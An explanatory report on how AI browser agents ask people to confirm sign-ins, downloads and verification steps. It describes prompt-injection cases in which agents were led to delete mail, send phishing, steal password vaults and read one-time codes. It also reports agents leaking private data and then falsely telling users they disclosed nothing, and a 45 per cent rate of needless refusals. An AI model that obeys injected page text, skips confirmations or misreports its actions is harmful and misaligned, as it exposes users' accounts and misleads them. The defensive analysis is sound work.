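# Human confirmation of sensitive actions by AI agents: passwords, downloads and verification steps

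## What agents do in a user's accounts and where a person is brought in

Human confirmation of sensitive actions is a safeguard for AI agents that work in a person's online accounts. The agent stops before certain steps and continues only once the person has agreed. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, not only by answering in text. A browser agent does this in a web browser by reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites. Once an agent has access to an account, it can do much of what the owner could, so developers require a person's involvement for some actions and forbid others outright. Typical sensitive actions involve passwords, payments or messages sent in the user's name, but the full list varies by product.

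The example throughout is a user who asks an agent to sign in to an electricity supplier's website, download the latest bill and change the contact number on the account. This is an ordinary request; OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests a similar task for the company's own agent, signing in to a utility account to compare plans.

### The working loop

The agent works with the same pages a person sees. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's first browser agent, divides the work into perception, reasoning and action. A screenshot is added to the model's context. The model works out the next step from that image and the earlier images and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. This cycle repeats until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

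The model only writes requests, and a separate program, which OpenAI's developer guide to computer use calls the application, carries them out. One example request in the guide contains two actions: click the search box, at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, then type the word "penguin". The application performs both in order, captures the changed screen and sends the picture back to the model. The model can request nine actions in all (click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait, take a screenshot), and its first request is sometimes just for a screenshot. Some agents work from the page's text and its list of buttons and fields instead of a picture, but the order of events is the same.

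The model's request has no effect on the page until the application executes it. The application can also reject the request or ask the user to approve it first. In one exercise in the guide, which uses a made-up parcel-pickup page, the application permits only screenshots and a left click on a single control. It checks the control's position again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval.

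That arrangement is simplest when each request is one click. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends instead that the model write a short script for the application to run. A single script can contain many clicks, so checking each request no longer means checking each action. In its companion integration guide, OpenAI tells developers to put the permission rules inside the environment where the script runs, on the principle that the model's request to act does not count as the user's permission.

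### Whose browser the agent uses

The accounts the agent can reach when it starts depend on whether the browser runs on the developer's computers or the user's own.

A remote browser runs on a separate computer in the cloud. One example is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks. It keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions, and according to OpenAI it does not use the open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords, extensions or existing sign-ins of the browser on the user's device. For the electricity errand, the user must therefore sign in before the agent can make progress. The agent can keep working after the user closes the laptop, and it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Some websites block the cloud browser as an automated visitor even though the same page opens normally for the user.

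A remote browser's isolation weakens as the user signs in to accounts. Each session stays in the browser for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the browser protects those accounts much less than accounts the user has never opened in it.

An agent in the user's own browser starts with access to every account the user is already signed in to there. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that lets Codex, the company's coding agent, work in Chrome on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. During installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all data on all websites and manage downloads. Codex applies narrower rules of its own, and by default it asks the user before it uses each new site.

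*Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's guide to its browser extension, warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working appears in its screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts. A user who sets one up gets some of the isolation of a remote browser.

An agent that works in the user's own browser may still send data off the user's machine. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Google's agent opens dedicated tabs in the user's Chrome, but the page interactions stream to Google's servers for processing. The ChatGPT desktop app has a mixed design. Its built-in browser runs on the user's computer but without the user's Chrome profile, so the user signs in there separately. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest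 Chrome when the user already has a session there.

### From Operator to late 2026

OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, on 23 January 2025 as a research preview with its own remote browser (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). According to a later note on the same page, Operator became ChatGPT agent in July 2025. That October, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

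Google added auto browse to Chrome in January 2026. By June, Exame's *Navegadores com IA* (2026) had listed it alongside OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's final day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) interpreted the closure and Comet's loss of momentum as a sign that the separate AI browser had failed as a format, though its functions survived elsewhere.

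In mid-October 2026 OpenAI updated its Chrome extension so that ChatGPT could act in the tabs a user already has open. These include tabs on sites where the user has signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The ordinary Chat mode only reads those tabs. Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) reports that Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files. Google's auto browse and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome also run in a browser that people already use, which brings the agent closer to accounts that are already open.

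### Prompt injection

On every pass through the loop, the model reads text that somebody else wrote. Prompt injection happens when the agent wrongly treats text in a page, email or file as an instruction. The person who wrote the text only needs the agent to read it, and doesn't need access to the user's computer.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document that came with the product, describes a harmless case in which the user told Operator to open Gmail and check the email. One message contained a link to a survey and a request to fill it in. Operator did not follow the link, and asked the user whether it should. Its question, however, described the message as an email from the user about a survey the user had asked it to complete, although the user had only told it to check the email. The pause gave the user a chance to refuse, but the question repeated the email's framing,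 and a person in a hurry could have said yes.

Developers train their models to ignore such text and add separate monitors that look for it. On 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, Operator's final model was susceptible in 23 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without mitigations. Anthropic now reports that fewer than 0.08 per cent of attacks on Claude in Chrome succeed in its internal testing. The tests differ, so the two figures don't show a trend, and both companies warn that the danger remains. People are brought in partly to stop attacks that get past the model.

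### Four ways to involve or protect the person

In a confirmation, the agent pauses, states what it is about to do and proceeds only if the user approves. When asked to email a request for a password reset, Operator drafted the message and then asked whether to send it.

In a handover, the user performs the step while the agent waits. In Operator, OpenAI called this "takeover mode" and said that the agent did not collect or screenshot what the user typed while the user was in control.

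In supervision mode, the agent may act only while the user is watching. Operator's version was called watch mode. On certain sites, such as email services, it paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page.

A refusal means the agent will not do the task, even if the user asks. Operator declined banking transactions, and Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from trading stocks.

Developers do not apply these categories consistently. On the day Operator launched, OpenAI wrote on one page that the user would take over for logins and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs), but its page on the underlying model listed both as actions for which the model seeks confirmation. The difference is large for passwords, because a user who takes over can enter the password without the model seeing it, whereas an agent that only asks for confirmation then types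 the password itself. Anthropic's guide lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need confirmation, but further down it lists inputting sensitive data among the things that Claude may not do. Checking who performs the step and what the model sees is safer than relying on the label.

ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for permission by default before it visits a new site, though the user can loosen that setting. OpenAI says that allowing a site does not remove the need to review important actions on it later.

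### The electricity bill, step by step

In a browser that has never held a session with the supplier, the errand runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | Sensitive point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the supplier's website and finds the sign-in page | |
| 2 | The username and password go into the form | Password |
| 3 | The supplier texts a code to the user's phone, and the code goes into the next form | One-time code |
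| 4 | The agent opens the billing page and looks for the latest bill | |
| 5 | The agent saves the bill as a PDF | Download |
| 6 | The agent opens the contact details and types the new number | |
| 7 | The agent presses the button that saves the change | Final submission |
| 8 | The agent reads the page again, checks the number and reports to the user | |

At step 2, the user of ChatGPT's cloud browser types the password into a secure form, which sends it directly to the remote browser without passing it to the model. The user also provides the code at step 3. These two steps form a verification flow, the procedure a site uses to check who is acting. They are also the steps most likely to be unnecessary, because the user may still be logged in to the supplier's site, either in their own Chrome or in the cloud browser from last month's session. In that case the agent starts at step 4, and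 the first sensitive point it reaches is the download.

Developers differ on whether downloading a file needs confirmation. Anthropic gives it as an example of a high-risk action that calls for confirmation. OpenAI's integration guide requires confirmation before an agent installs or runs newly downloaded software, but has no entry for simply saving a document.

Step 6 is a borderline case. Under the same guide, contact information is sensitive data, and typing it into a form counts as sending it, since a web page can read a field before anyone presses a button. But the user supplied the number for exactly this purpose, and the guide accepts a specific approval in the original request. Step 7 needs a fresh confirmation at the moment it happens, however clear the original request was, because it submits something to a third party on the user's behalf. A useful confirmation question would give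 the new number in full, name the supplier and explain that the change will take effect on the account. A wrong digit is a nuisance the user can correct the next day if the supplier uses the number only for service calls, but it could lock the user out if the supplier also sends its sign-in codes there.

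## Why some actions are held for a person

### Severity and ease of reversal

In January 2025, OpenAI decided which of Operator's actions needed a person by weighing how much harm a mistake could do to the user or to other people, and how easily it could be reversed. It applied these criteria to both tasks (what the user wants done) and actions (the steps the agent takes to do it). In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a pair of shoes, and the agent searches, goes to the retailer's checkout page and completes the purchase. Only the last step can leave the user with the wrong shoes, so the policy puts the safeguard there. The same policy covers sending an email and deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered a few tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, so risky that the agent should refuse them.

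An action can be hard to reverse without being serious. A sender usually can't recall an email with a typo in it, yet OpenAI counts that as a very minor mistake. A large transfer to the wrong party is at the severe end of its scale, largely because the money is hard to recover. The person who approves an action also isn't always the one harmed by it. An email sent to the wrong recipient, for example, may contain a colleague's confidential material.

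### What a confirmation can stop

OpenAI traced harm to three sources: users who ask for something harmful, models that make harmful mistakes, and hostile websites.

Asking for confirmation does not stop a user who wants to cause harm, because that user can approve the action, so developers rely on refusals instead. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to order 50 grams of a regulated chemical to a home address, and Operator declines. It refused 97 per cent of such tasks on an internal test set. The same caution led it to needlessly refuse 45 per cent of the harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4o, its underlying model.

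Confirmations are best suited to catching the model's mistakes, because the user knows what they asked for and can compare it with what the agent is about to do. This works well for a recipient's name or a delivery date but badly for long strings of random characters. Operator almost always copied API keys and Bitcoin wallet addresses by reading them off the screenshot, which led to errors. A person who glances at a wallet address before approving a payment is unlikely to notice one wrong character.

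Confirmations protect only partly against hostile websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, presents the confirmations in Google's browser as guardrails against both model mistakes and hostile input. OpenAI called its own "speed bumps" for attackers, a more modest description that fits the evidence better. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a test in which an email posed as a message from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no additional confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic ran the test in autonomous mode, an experimental setting with fewer confirmations, so the default mode might have done better, and the company says that later defences stop this particular attack. But whenever a model decides for itself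 when to ask, an email that misleads it can also persuade it not to ask.

Google puts a check outside the model that reads the page. A second model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action, so text on a page can't reach it directly. It vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal.

Other attacks involve no step that anyone would think to confirm. An agent can leak private data by opening a web address that contains the data, so Chrome only lets its model write addresses that are known and public. Some attacks are also invisible to a person who checks the page before approving an action. Anthropic tested form fields hidden from view, and instructions in the web address or tab title that only an agent might read. Across four such attack types, new defences cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

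### Mistakes without an attacker

OpenAI also measured how often the agent went wrong on its own. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

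- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

These results come from an early 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to the error rate of an agent in late 2026. The sample was also small, and five serious errors in 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The list is still useful as a record of the kinds of mistake the model made. They are ordinary mistakes, and in most of the five cases a short question naming the recipient, date or item would have given the user a fair chance to object.

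OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90 per cent. That looks optimistic as a forecast for home use. On a separate set of tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. If the two sets of tasks are similar, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the errors they were asked about to achieve that reduction.

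### How often hostile pages succeed

Prompt injection is the better-measured danger, mostly because Anthropic has published repeated tests of its browser agents. In the first test, attacks succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time with the new defences in place, which Willison called "a catastrophic failure rate".

| Date | Model or product | Test | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
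|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |

The August 2025 figures come from autonomous mode, so they measure the model and its filters without most of the help a person might have given. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the default setting kept the user much more involved, but he doubted that this would be enough, because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

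Anthropic's late-2025 test used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. The two rows for July 2026 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and both cover versions that reason at length before acting. In the July test, professional attackers wrote the injections, the environments had never appeared in training, and a program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combine a filter on what the model reads with another that blocks dangerous actions.

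The rows don't form a trend, since the tests changed and probably got harder, so comparisons within a row are safer. Opus 4.8 fell for almost a third of the attempts on its own and one in 1,290 with auto mode, so nearly all of its protection came from the filters around the model. The figure of under 0.08 per cent on Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome is about the same as that one-in-1,290 rate. Opus 5 had no failures, but with only 129 scenarios, its true failure rate on scenarios like these could still be 2 or 3 per cent.

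Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Figures for rival browser agents are scarce. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for the generation of models around Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that OpenAI had published one injection evaluation, for connectors (links between the model and outside services), and Google had published none. Anthropic does compare the companies on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers try to trigger irreversible harm such as data destruction or unintended payments. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and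 general computer use, not browser agents specifically, and Anthropic reported the comparison itself.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the zero as a possible turning point, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity used calendar invitations, emails and social media posts to take control of five companies' browser agents. Claude's extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge, and Google's agent deleted rented servers at Amazon Web Services. Google fixed everything Zenity reported. Other companies said that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or didn't think them worth fixing. The demonstrations don't show how often such attacks work, but they show that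 attacks are possible, so a zero on a fixed test set isn't a good enough reason for agents to stop asking for confirmation.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Severity and reversibility explain which actions deserve attention, but whether a question is worth asking also depends on how often the agent is wrong and how well the person checks. A simple calculation combines these factors. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that the person catches the error when asked, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the loss from the interruption itself.

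If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the errors that the person misses still go through, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, and the user also pays c. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves p × q × L − c. The agent should ask when

p × q × L > c.

For illustration, suppose a purchase has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong purchase loses $200, and asking the user to confirm takes time and attention worth 50 cents. Let q be the chance that the user catches a wrong purchase when asked. If the user is attentive (q = 0.8), asking prevents $1.60 of expected loss, a net gain of $1.10. If the user clicks through (q = 0.1), it prevents only 20 cents, a net loss of 30 cents. Asking breaks even at q = 0.25. Whether to ask about the same purchase therefore depends on the user, and so on how people respond to repeated prompts, which this report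 discusses later.

An agent that makes fewer serious errors should ask for confirmation less often. Suppose the person catches 80 per cent of those errors (q = 0.8) and each confirmation costs 50 cents (c = $0.50). An agent with a serious error rate of 5 per cent, the rate per prompt for Operator's unprotected model, should then ask before any action that could lose more than $12.50. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent, the threshold rises to $125.

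An attacker changes the calculation because p, q and L no longer vary independently. Whoever writes the injected text chooses the action, and will choose one with a large L. They can also supply a plausible reason for the action, which the agent may repeat in its question, lowering q. The average error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to p on a page written to deceive the agent.

The same calculation explains why some actions are refused or handed to the user. Even when the agent asks first, an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L remains. With p at 1 per cent, q at 0.8 and a possible loss of $100,000, that is $200 per action, more than most tasks are worth, so a developer may reasonably forbid the task. If the user performs the step instead, the agent's error rate no longer affects that step, but the interruption is longer. The choice between these responses changes as agents improve. In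 August 2025 Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services sites. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude asks for permission before opening one.

Researchers developed decision models of this kind long before browser agents existed. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave software three options: act, ask or do nothing. His example was a program that offered to schedule meetings from the text of an email. Comparing the options' expected benefits gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants help. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the higher one and asks in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, let a robot act, switch itself off or leave the decision to a person. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never the worse choice. If the person can err, deferring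 is better only when the robot's own uncertainty is large enough to outweigh those errors. A browser agent needs to account for both the burden of asking, which only Horvitz's model includes of these two, and mistaken approvals, which only the basic off-switch model represents separately.

Companies' published rules are cruder than either model. OpenAI's two criteria for Operator depend only on L, which in effect assumes that p and q are high enough to justify asking about every action in a category. Chrome's rules also depend largely on L. Parker describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, a confirmation before any sign-in with a saved password, and a mixture of rules and model judgement for purchases, messages and other consequential steps. Claude in Chrome's automatic setting comes closest to estimating p because, according to Anthropic, it screens each action for risk and pauses or blocks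 only those that look unsafe. None of the three explicitly accounts for how carefully the user reads.

### Passwords, downloads and verification steps

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Ease of reversal | What asking can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a password | Whoever runs a fake sign-in page gets into the account | The user can change the password, unless an intruder does so first; copied data stays copied | Helps if the user checks the site's address |
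| Downloading a file | Slight for an electricity bill; severe if the file is malware and something runs it | Deleting an unopened file takes seconds; cleaning an infected computer may not fully work | Helps little when saving a known document, more before running a program |
| Entering a one-time code | The code can complete a sign-in that the user never wanted | The code expires, but the session it opened may last | Helps if the question names the account and the reason |
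| Solving a CAPTCHA | The site loses its check against automated visitors | The site may block the visitor later | Settles little, because the user can't consent for the site |

Zenity's demonstrations show why the first and third rows rank high. SC Media reports that, in Perplexity's Comet, the researchers took all the passwords from a user's 1Password account, changed its master password and stole the secret key for recovering the account. People usually change a password to recover from a theft, but here the attackers could change it to lock the owner out. Claude's extension got through two-step sign-ins by waiting for the one-time codes to arrive by email. An agent with access to the inbox can complete both steps itself, so it hands control to the person only if a separate rule requires it.

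The case for treating downloads as sensitive depends largely on what happens after the file is saved. In Microsoft Edge, a malicious calendar invitation sent the agent to a site that ran malware in the background. Requiring confirmation before saving files would not have helped if the attack never appeared as a download.

CAPTCHAs differ from the other cases because they mainly protect the website's interests, so Anthropic forbids Claude from bypassing them, whatever the user says.

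### Whether reversibility belongs to the action or the case

One objection to all such tables is that they sort actions by kind, while reversibility depends on the particular case. OpenAI's own examples support this. Operator asked before it deleted every email under a user's "GitHub Notifications" label. A mistaken deletion would be easy to undo if the mail service kept deleted messages for a month, but not if it erased them at once. Similarly, a user can cancel a wrong food order in two minutes, but only before the kitchen starts cooking.

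The wrong date in the medication reminder could be corrected in seconds, but somebody had to notice it before the person missed a dose. The bulk removal of labels left the emails intact, but the user may have had no record of which ones had carried the label. SC Media reports that Zenity's researchers had Atlas make private code repositories public. The owner could switch the setting back, but that would not recover anything others had already copied.

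The decision rule can account for this if L is the average loss over the possible outcomes. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the buyer notices a wrong purchase in time nine times out of ten and pays $5 to return it, but otherwise loses the full $200. L is then $24.50. At p = 1 per cent and q = 0.8, asking prevents an average loss of about 20 cents, too little to justify a 50-cent interruption. If the shop accepts no returns, L is $200 again and the agent should ask.

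The objection is right about what reversibility is, but it doesn't follow that agents should decide each case on its merits. An agent would then have to find out whether a return policy exists or a deleted message can be restored, and it would often learn this from the same page that may have been written to deceive it. An attacker who can write "no additional confirmation required" can just as easily write that the user may cancel at any time. A rule about kinds of action is less precise, but a developer can enforce it in ordinary code outside the model, where page text can't override it.

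A fixed rule that requires confirmation makes the agent ask some unnecessary questions. Such rules make most sense where the worst plausible outcome is severe whatever is written on the page, as with passwords, one-time codes and running new software. The agent can reasonably use its own judgement when saving a PDF or relabelling an email, provided that a mistake would waste only a few minutes of the user's time.

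## Entering passwords and other credentials

An agent that knows the password to a user's electricity account can fetch the latest bill, but it can also sign in again next month from another computer, read every past bill, change the address on the account or close it. If the user has the same password on other accounts, it works there too. Security engineers call such a credential a bearer secret, because a service accepts it from anyone who presents it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, argues that bearer secrets are riskier with agents than with human developers, partly because agents act at machine speed and nobody checks each step.

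A signed-in session gives an agent somewhat less than the password does. The session ends when the user logs out or the site's time limit runs out, and many sites require the current password to set a new one, so an agent with only the session can't change it.

Letting an agent sign in to an account creates two risks. The password may leak through the model, its logs or a fake sign-in page, and whoever gets it can then use the account without the agent. Even if the password stays secret, the agent may do something harmful once it is signed in. Developers have made far more progress on preventing leaks than on preventing harmful actions after sign-in.

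### When the agent types the password

In the simplest design, the user includes the password in the request and the agent types it into the form. OpenAI allows developers to treat that request as sufficient approval to log in, provided the user asked to visit the site and explicitly permitted the login. The user may therefore approve the login before the agent finds the sign-in page.

In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) says that users paste in their passwords to keep a task moving when an agent pauses at a login page. Wang is chief technology officer of 1Password, a password manager that sells an alternative. Research with users suggests that many would rather not share their credentials. A participant in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information". *PrivWeb* (2025) reports extreme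 reluctance to give agents access to passwords, but some participants shared personal data more readily because they assumed it had already leaked. People may also act differently when a task has stalled at a login page.

With this design, the model sees the whole password, and several other systems may too. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes how a secret put in a prompt can be copied into the model's context, the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all before the agent has contacted the service. The paper concerns the keys that programs use, but a password pasted into a chat takes much the same route. Deleting the conversation may leave the other copies in place, and a prompt injection or an ordinary error can later expose one of them. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic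 AI* (2026) reports that developers still lack standard practices for handling secrets in agent systems.

Telling the model to keep a secret is weak protection. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had read private information on one site and had instructions not to disclose it on another. The agents' actions revealed the information in 61.1 per cent of sessions, and in about a third of those the agent's final message told the user that it had disclosed nothing. This rate doesn't apply to passwords, because an agent has to write a password out to leak it, whereas it can reveal its user's employer just by choosing one link over another.

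OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so a confirmation at the "Sign in" button comes too late to protect a password. OpenAI tells developers to delay confirmation questions until the last moment, but makes an explicit exception for typing sensitive data. The question should state what the agent will share, who will receive it and why.

An agent can only tell who will receive a user's credentials if it knows whose page it is on. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested this on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had account details for fictional services, along with tools for opening pages and submitting forms. Some sign-in pages were genuine, and others had a sign of fraud, such as a one-character change in the address or a certificate warning. All seven models submitted account details to fake pages, and all did so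 again in a second set of tests, where the user had only asked them to sort an inbox.

Most of the defences that reduced leaks also made the agents abandon genuine tasks. However, when the user had asked for a sign-in, giving the models a list of genuine addresses and telling them to check it reduced both leaks and needless refusals for most models. The services were invented, so a model without the list couldn't recognise a genuine address from its training, as it might with Amazon's. The test is therefore harder than signing in to a large shop would be, but fairly realistic for a small electricity supplier.

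Ahmed and colleagues also sent phishing emails about tasks that did need attention. An agent succeeded if it ignored the link, found the trusted address in its records and signed in there without leaking anything. Success rates ranged from zero to 27.7 per cent. Even an agent that avoids the phishing link will usually leave the real task undone, such as paying a bill, so somebody has to check for unfinished tasks.

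### When the person types the password

When an agent hands control to the user, as in Operator's takeover mode, the password stays out of the model's context and, according to OpenAI, out of its screenshots. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini Spark, an agent that can work in a remote browser after the user closes their device. When a site requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over.

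The user consents by entering the credentials, so no separate confirmation is needed. The model sees the sign-in page beforehand and whatever is on the screen afterwards. If a sign-in fails and the password is still visible when the user hands back control, the next screenshot could include it. OpenAI tells developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots. With a remote browser, the password also passes through the developer's systems, and the user has to rely on the developer's assurance that those systems don't record it.

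Having the user take over to enter credentials gives less protection against fake pages. The user may trust a page because the agent chose it. OpenAI's cloud browser also can't access passwords saved on the user's device, so the user loses the warning that a password manager gives when it doesn't recognise a site.

### When a password manager fills the form

A password manager stores logins and can enter them without showing them to the agent. In Chrome, the user confirms any sign-in with a saved password, and, according to Parker, the model has no direct access to the passwords. Google keeps a list of sites that the user has allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically, and each site stays there until the user deletes it. A user who approves a sign-in to fetch one bill may therefore also be approving later sign-ins to the same site.

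1Password released a version for Anthropic's agent, called 1Password for Claude, on 16 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). 1Password asks for approval again in each new agent session. A sign-in goes as follows:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a credential. It describes what it is trying to do and can add a short reason.
2. 1Password looks for matching logins and shows the request in its own desktop app, outside the browser.
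3. The user approves the suggested login, picks another or refuses. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* adds that the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
4. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields.
5. Claude learns whether the sign-in worked and resumes.

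Claude can see the login's title, the username or email address and the websites saved with it, but never the password. 1Password keeps the approved login encrypted in memory and discards it when the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass, whichever comes first. While Claude controls a tab, the 1Password extension removes its buttons and suggestions from the page so that Claude can't click them to reach other logins.

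Step 2 partly addresses the problem shown by Operator's survey email, where the agent's question repeated the attacker's story. 1Password treats the whole request as an untrusted claim and displays it as plain text, so the request can't trigger the release of a credential or imitate 1Password's interface. But Claude still writes the short reason shown to the user, and if Claude has been misled, that reason may be false. The user is safer judging by the site and the login than by the explanation.

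The most useful protection against phishing is that 1Password fills a login only on a page whose address matches the saved one. An attacker can copy a supplier's logo and layout well enough to fool a person or a model, but can't normally put the copy at the supplier's own address. This check resembles the list of genuine addresses that helped most models in *CredLeakBench*, except that ordinary code compares the addresses and the model can't affect the result.

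A user can still undo this protection. 1Password advises people who don't see the right login to check that the login's saved address matches the sign-in page, and to edit it if it doesn't. This helps when the supplier has moved its login page, but on a fake page it could lead the password manager to offer the password to the attacker's site. The address check also can't help if an attacker has planted a script on the genuine page, because the script can read whatever is entered in the form. Asking before each fill also matters, because *LoginTrap* (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic filling exposed passwords without any action by the user.

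This account of the design comes from the companies that built it. At launch, The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* said that whether the design holds up against prompt injection "remains to be seen". The closest outside evidence is Zenity's takeover of a 1Password account through the Comet browser, which predates the Claude product. The Decoder reports that Zenity told both companies about the weaknesses in late 2025, and that some of the fixes work only if users change their settings. Hiding the extension while an agent is in control looks like a response to the same kind of weakness, but no outside test has yet shown how well it works.

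The first version of 1Password for Claude runs only on Macs and doesn't support passkeys, which replace the password with a key tied to one site. It also may not work on sites that offer "Sign in with Google".

### Changing a password automatically

Chrome can also change some passwords for the user. Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* announced one-click replacement of compromised passwords on supported sites such as Spotify and Duolingo. Chrome offers the change when a saved password appears in a public data breach, according to Google's *Automated password change*. The feature is for adults in the United States who use Chrome's sync and password saving, and it works on a limited number of English-language sites.

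The user clicks to approve replacing one password on one site. During the change, Google processes the page's address, title and content. By default, it can also use consumers' data from the feature to improve its AI models, and human reviewers may read some of that data.

In August 2026, Android Authority tried a test version of Chrome that extended the feature to weak and reused passwords. Chrome stalled while signing in and then showed an error message that it couldn't update the password. That failure is harmless, but it would be worse if the site accepted a new password and the browser failed to save it, because the user would then know only the old one.

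OpenAI's guidance is stricter. The agent may help with the earlier steps of a password change, but the person must take over for the final step. The difference makes sense because Chrome changes passwords it already stores, so it has a proper place to keep the new one. A general-purpose agent might have nowhere to put the new password except the conversation.

### Delegated access and consent screens

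OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program access to an account without giving it the password. The program sends the user to the service's own website, where the user signs in and sees a consent screen. The screen names the program and lists the permissions it is requesting, which OAuth calls scopes. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, which the program sends with each later request. For example, a calendar service might issue a token that allows reading appointments but not deleting them. The user can usually revoke the token without changing the password.

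The user approves a program and a list of permissions, and the model doesn't need to see the token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that keep the real credential and give the agent only a reference to it, which a thief couldn't use. The agent can still do everything the permissions allow until the token expires or the user revokes it.

Those scopes are often broad, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds in the Model Context Protocol, a common OAuth-based standard for connecting models to outside tools. A scope called "manage account" at the electricity supplier could cover both the contact number and the bank details. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists OAuth extensions that narrow access, for example by tying a token to one service or by specifying in a structured format what the user has authorised.

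*AI Identity* points out that OAuth also assumes a person who is present to consent and a single handoff from one program to one service. An agent may work overnight or pass part of the job to another agent. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user, or to give it a broad key that never changes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate delegation token, signed by the user, that identifies the agent, its limits and its expiry date. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that revoking access should also stop any automated steps still waiting to run. All of this needs the site's cooperation, and whether a site must accept an agent's sign-in is a separate legal dispute.

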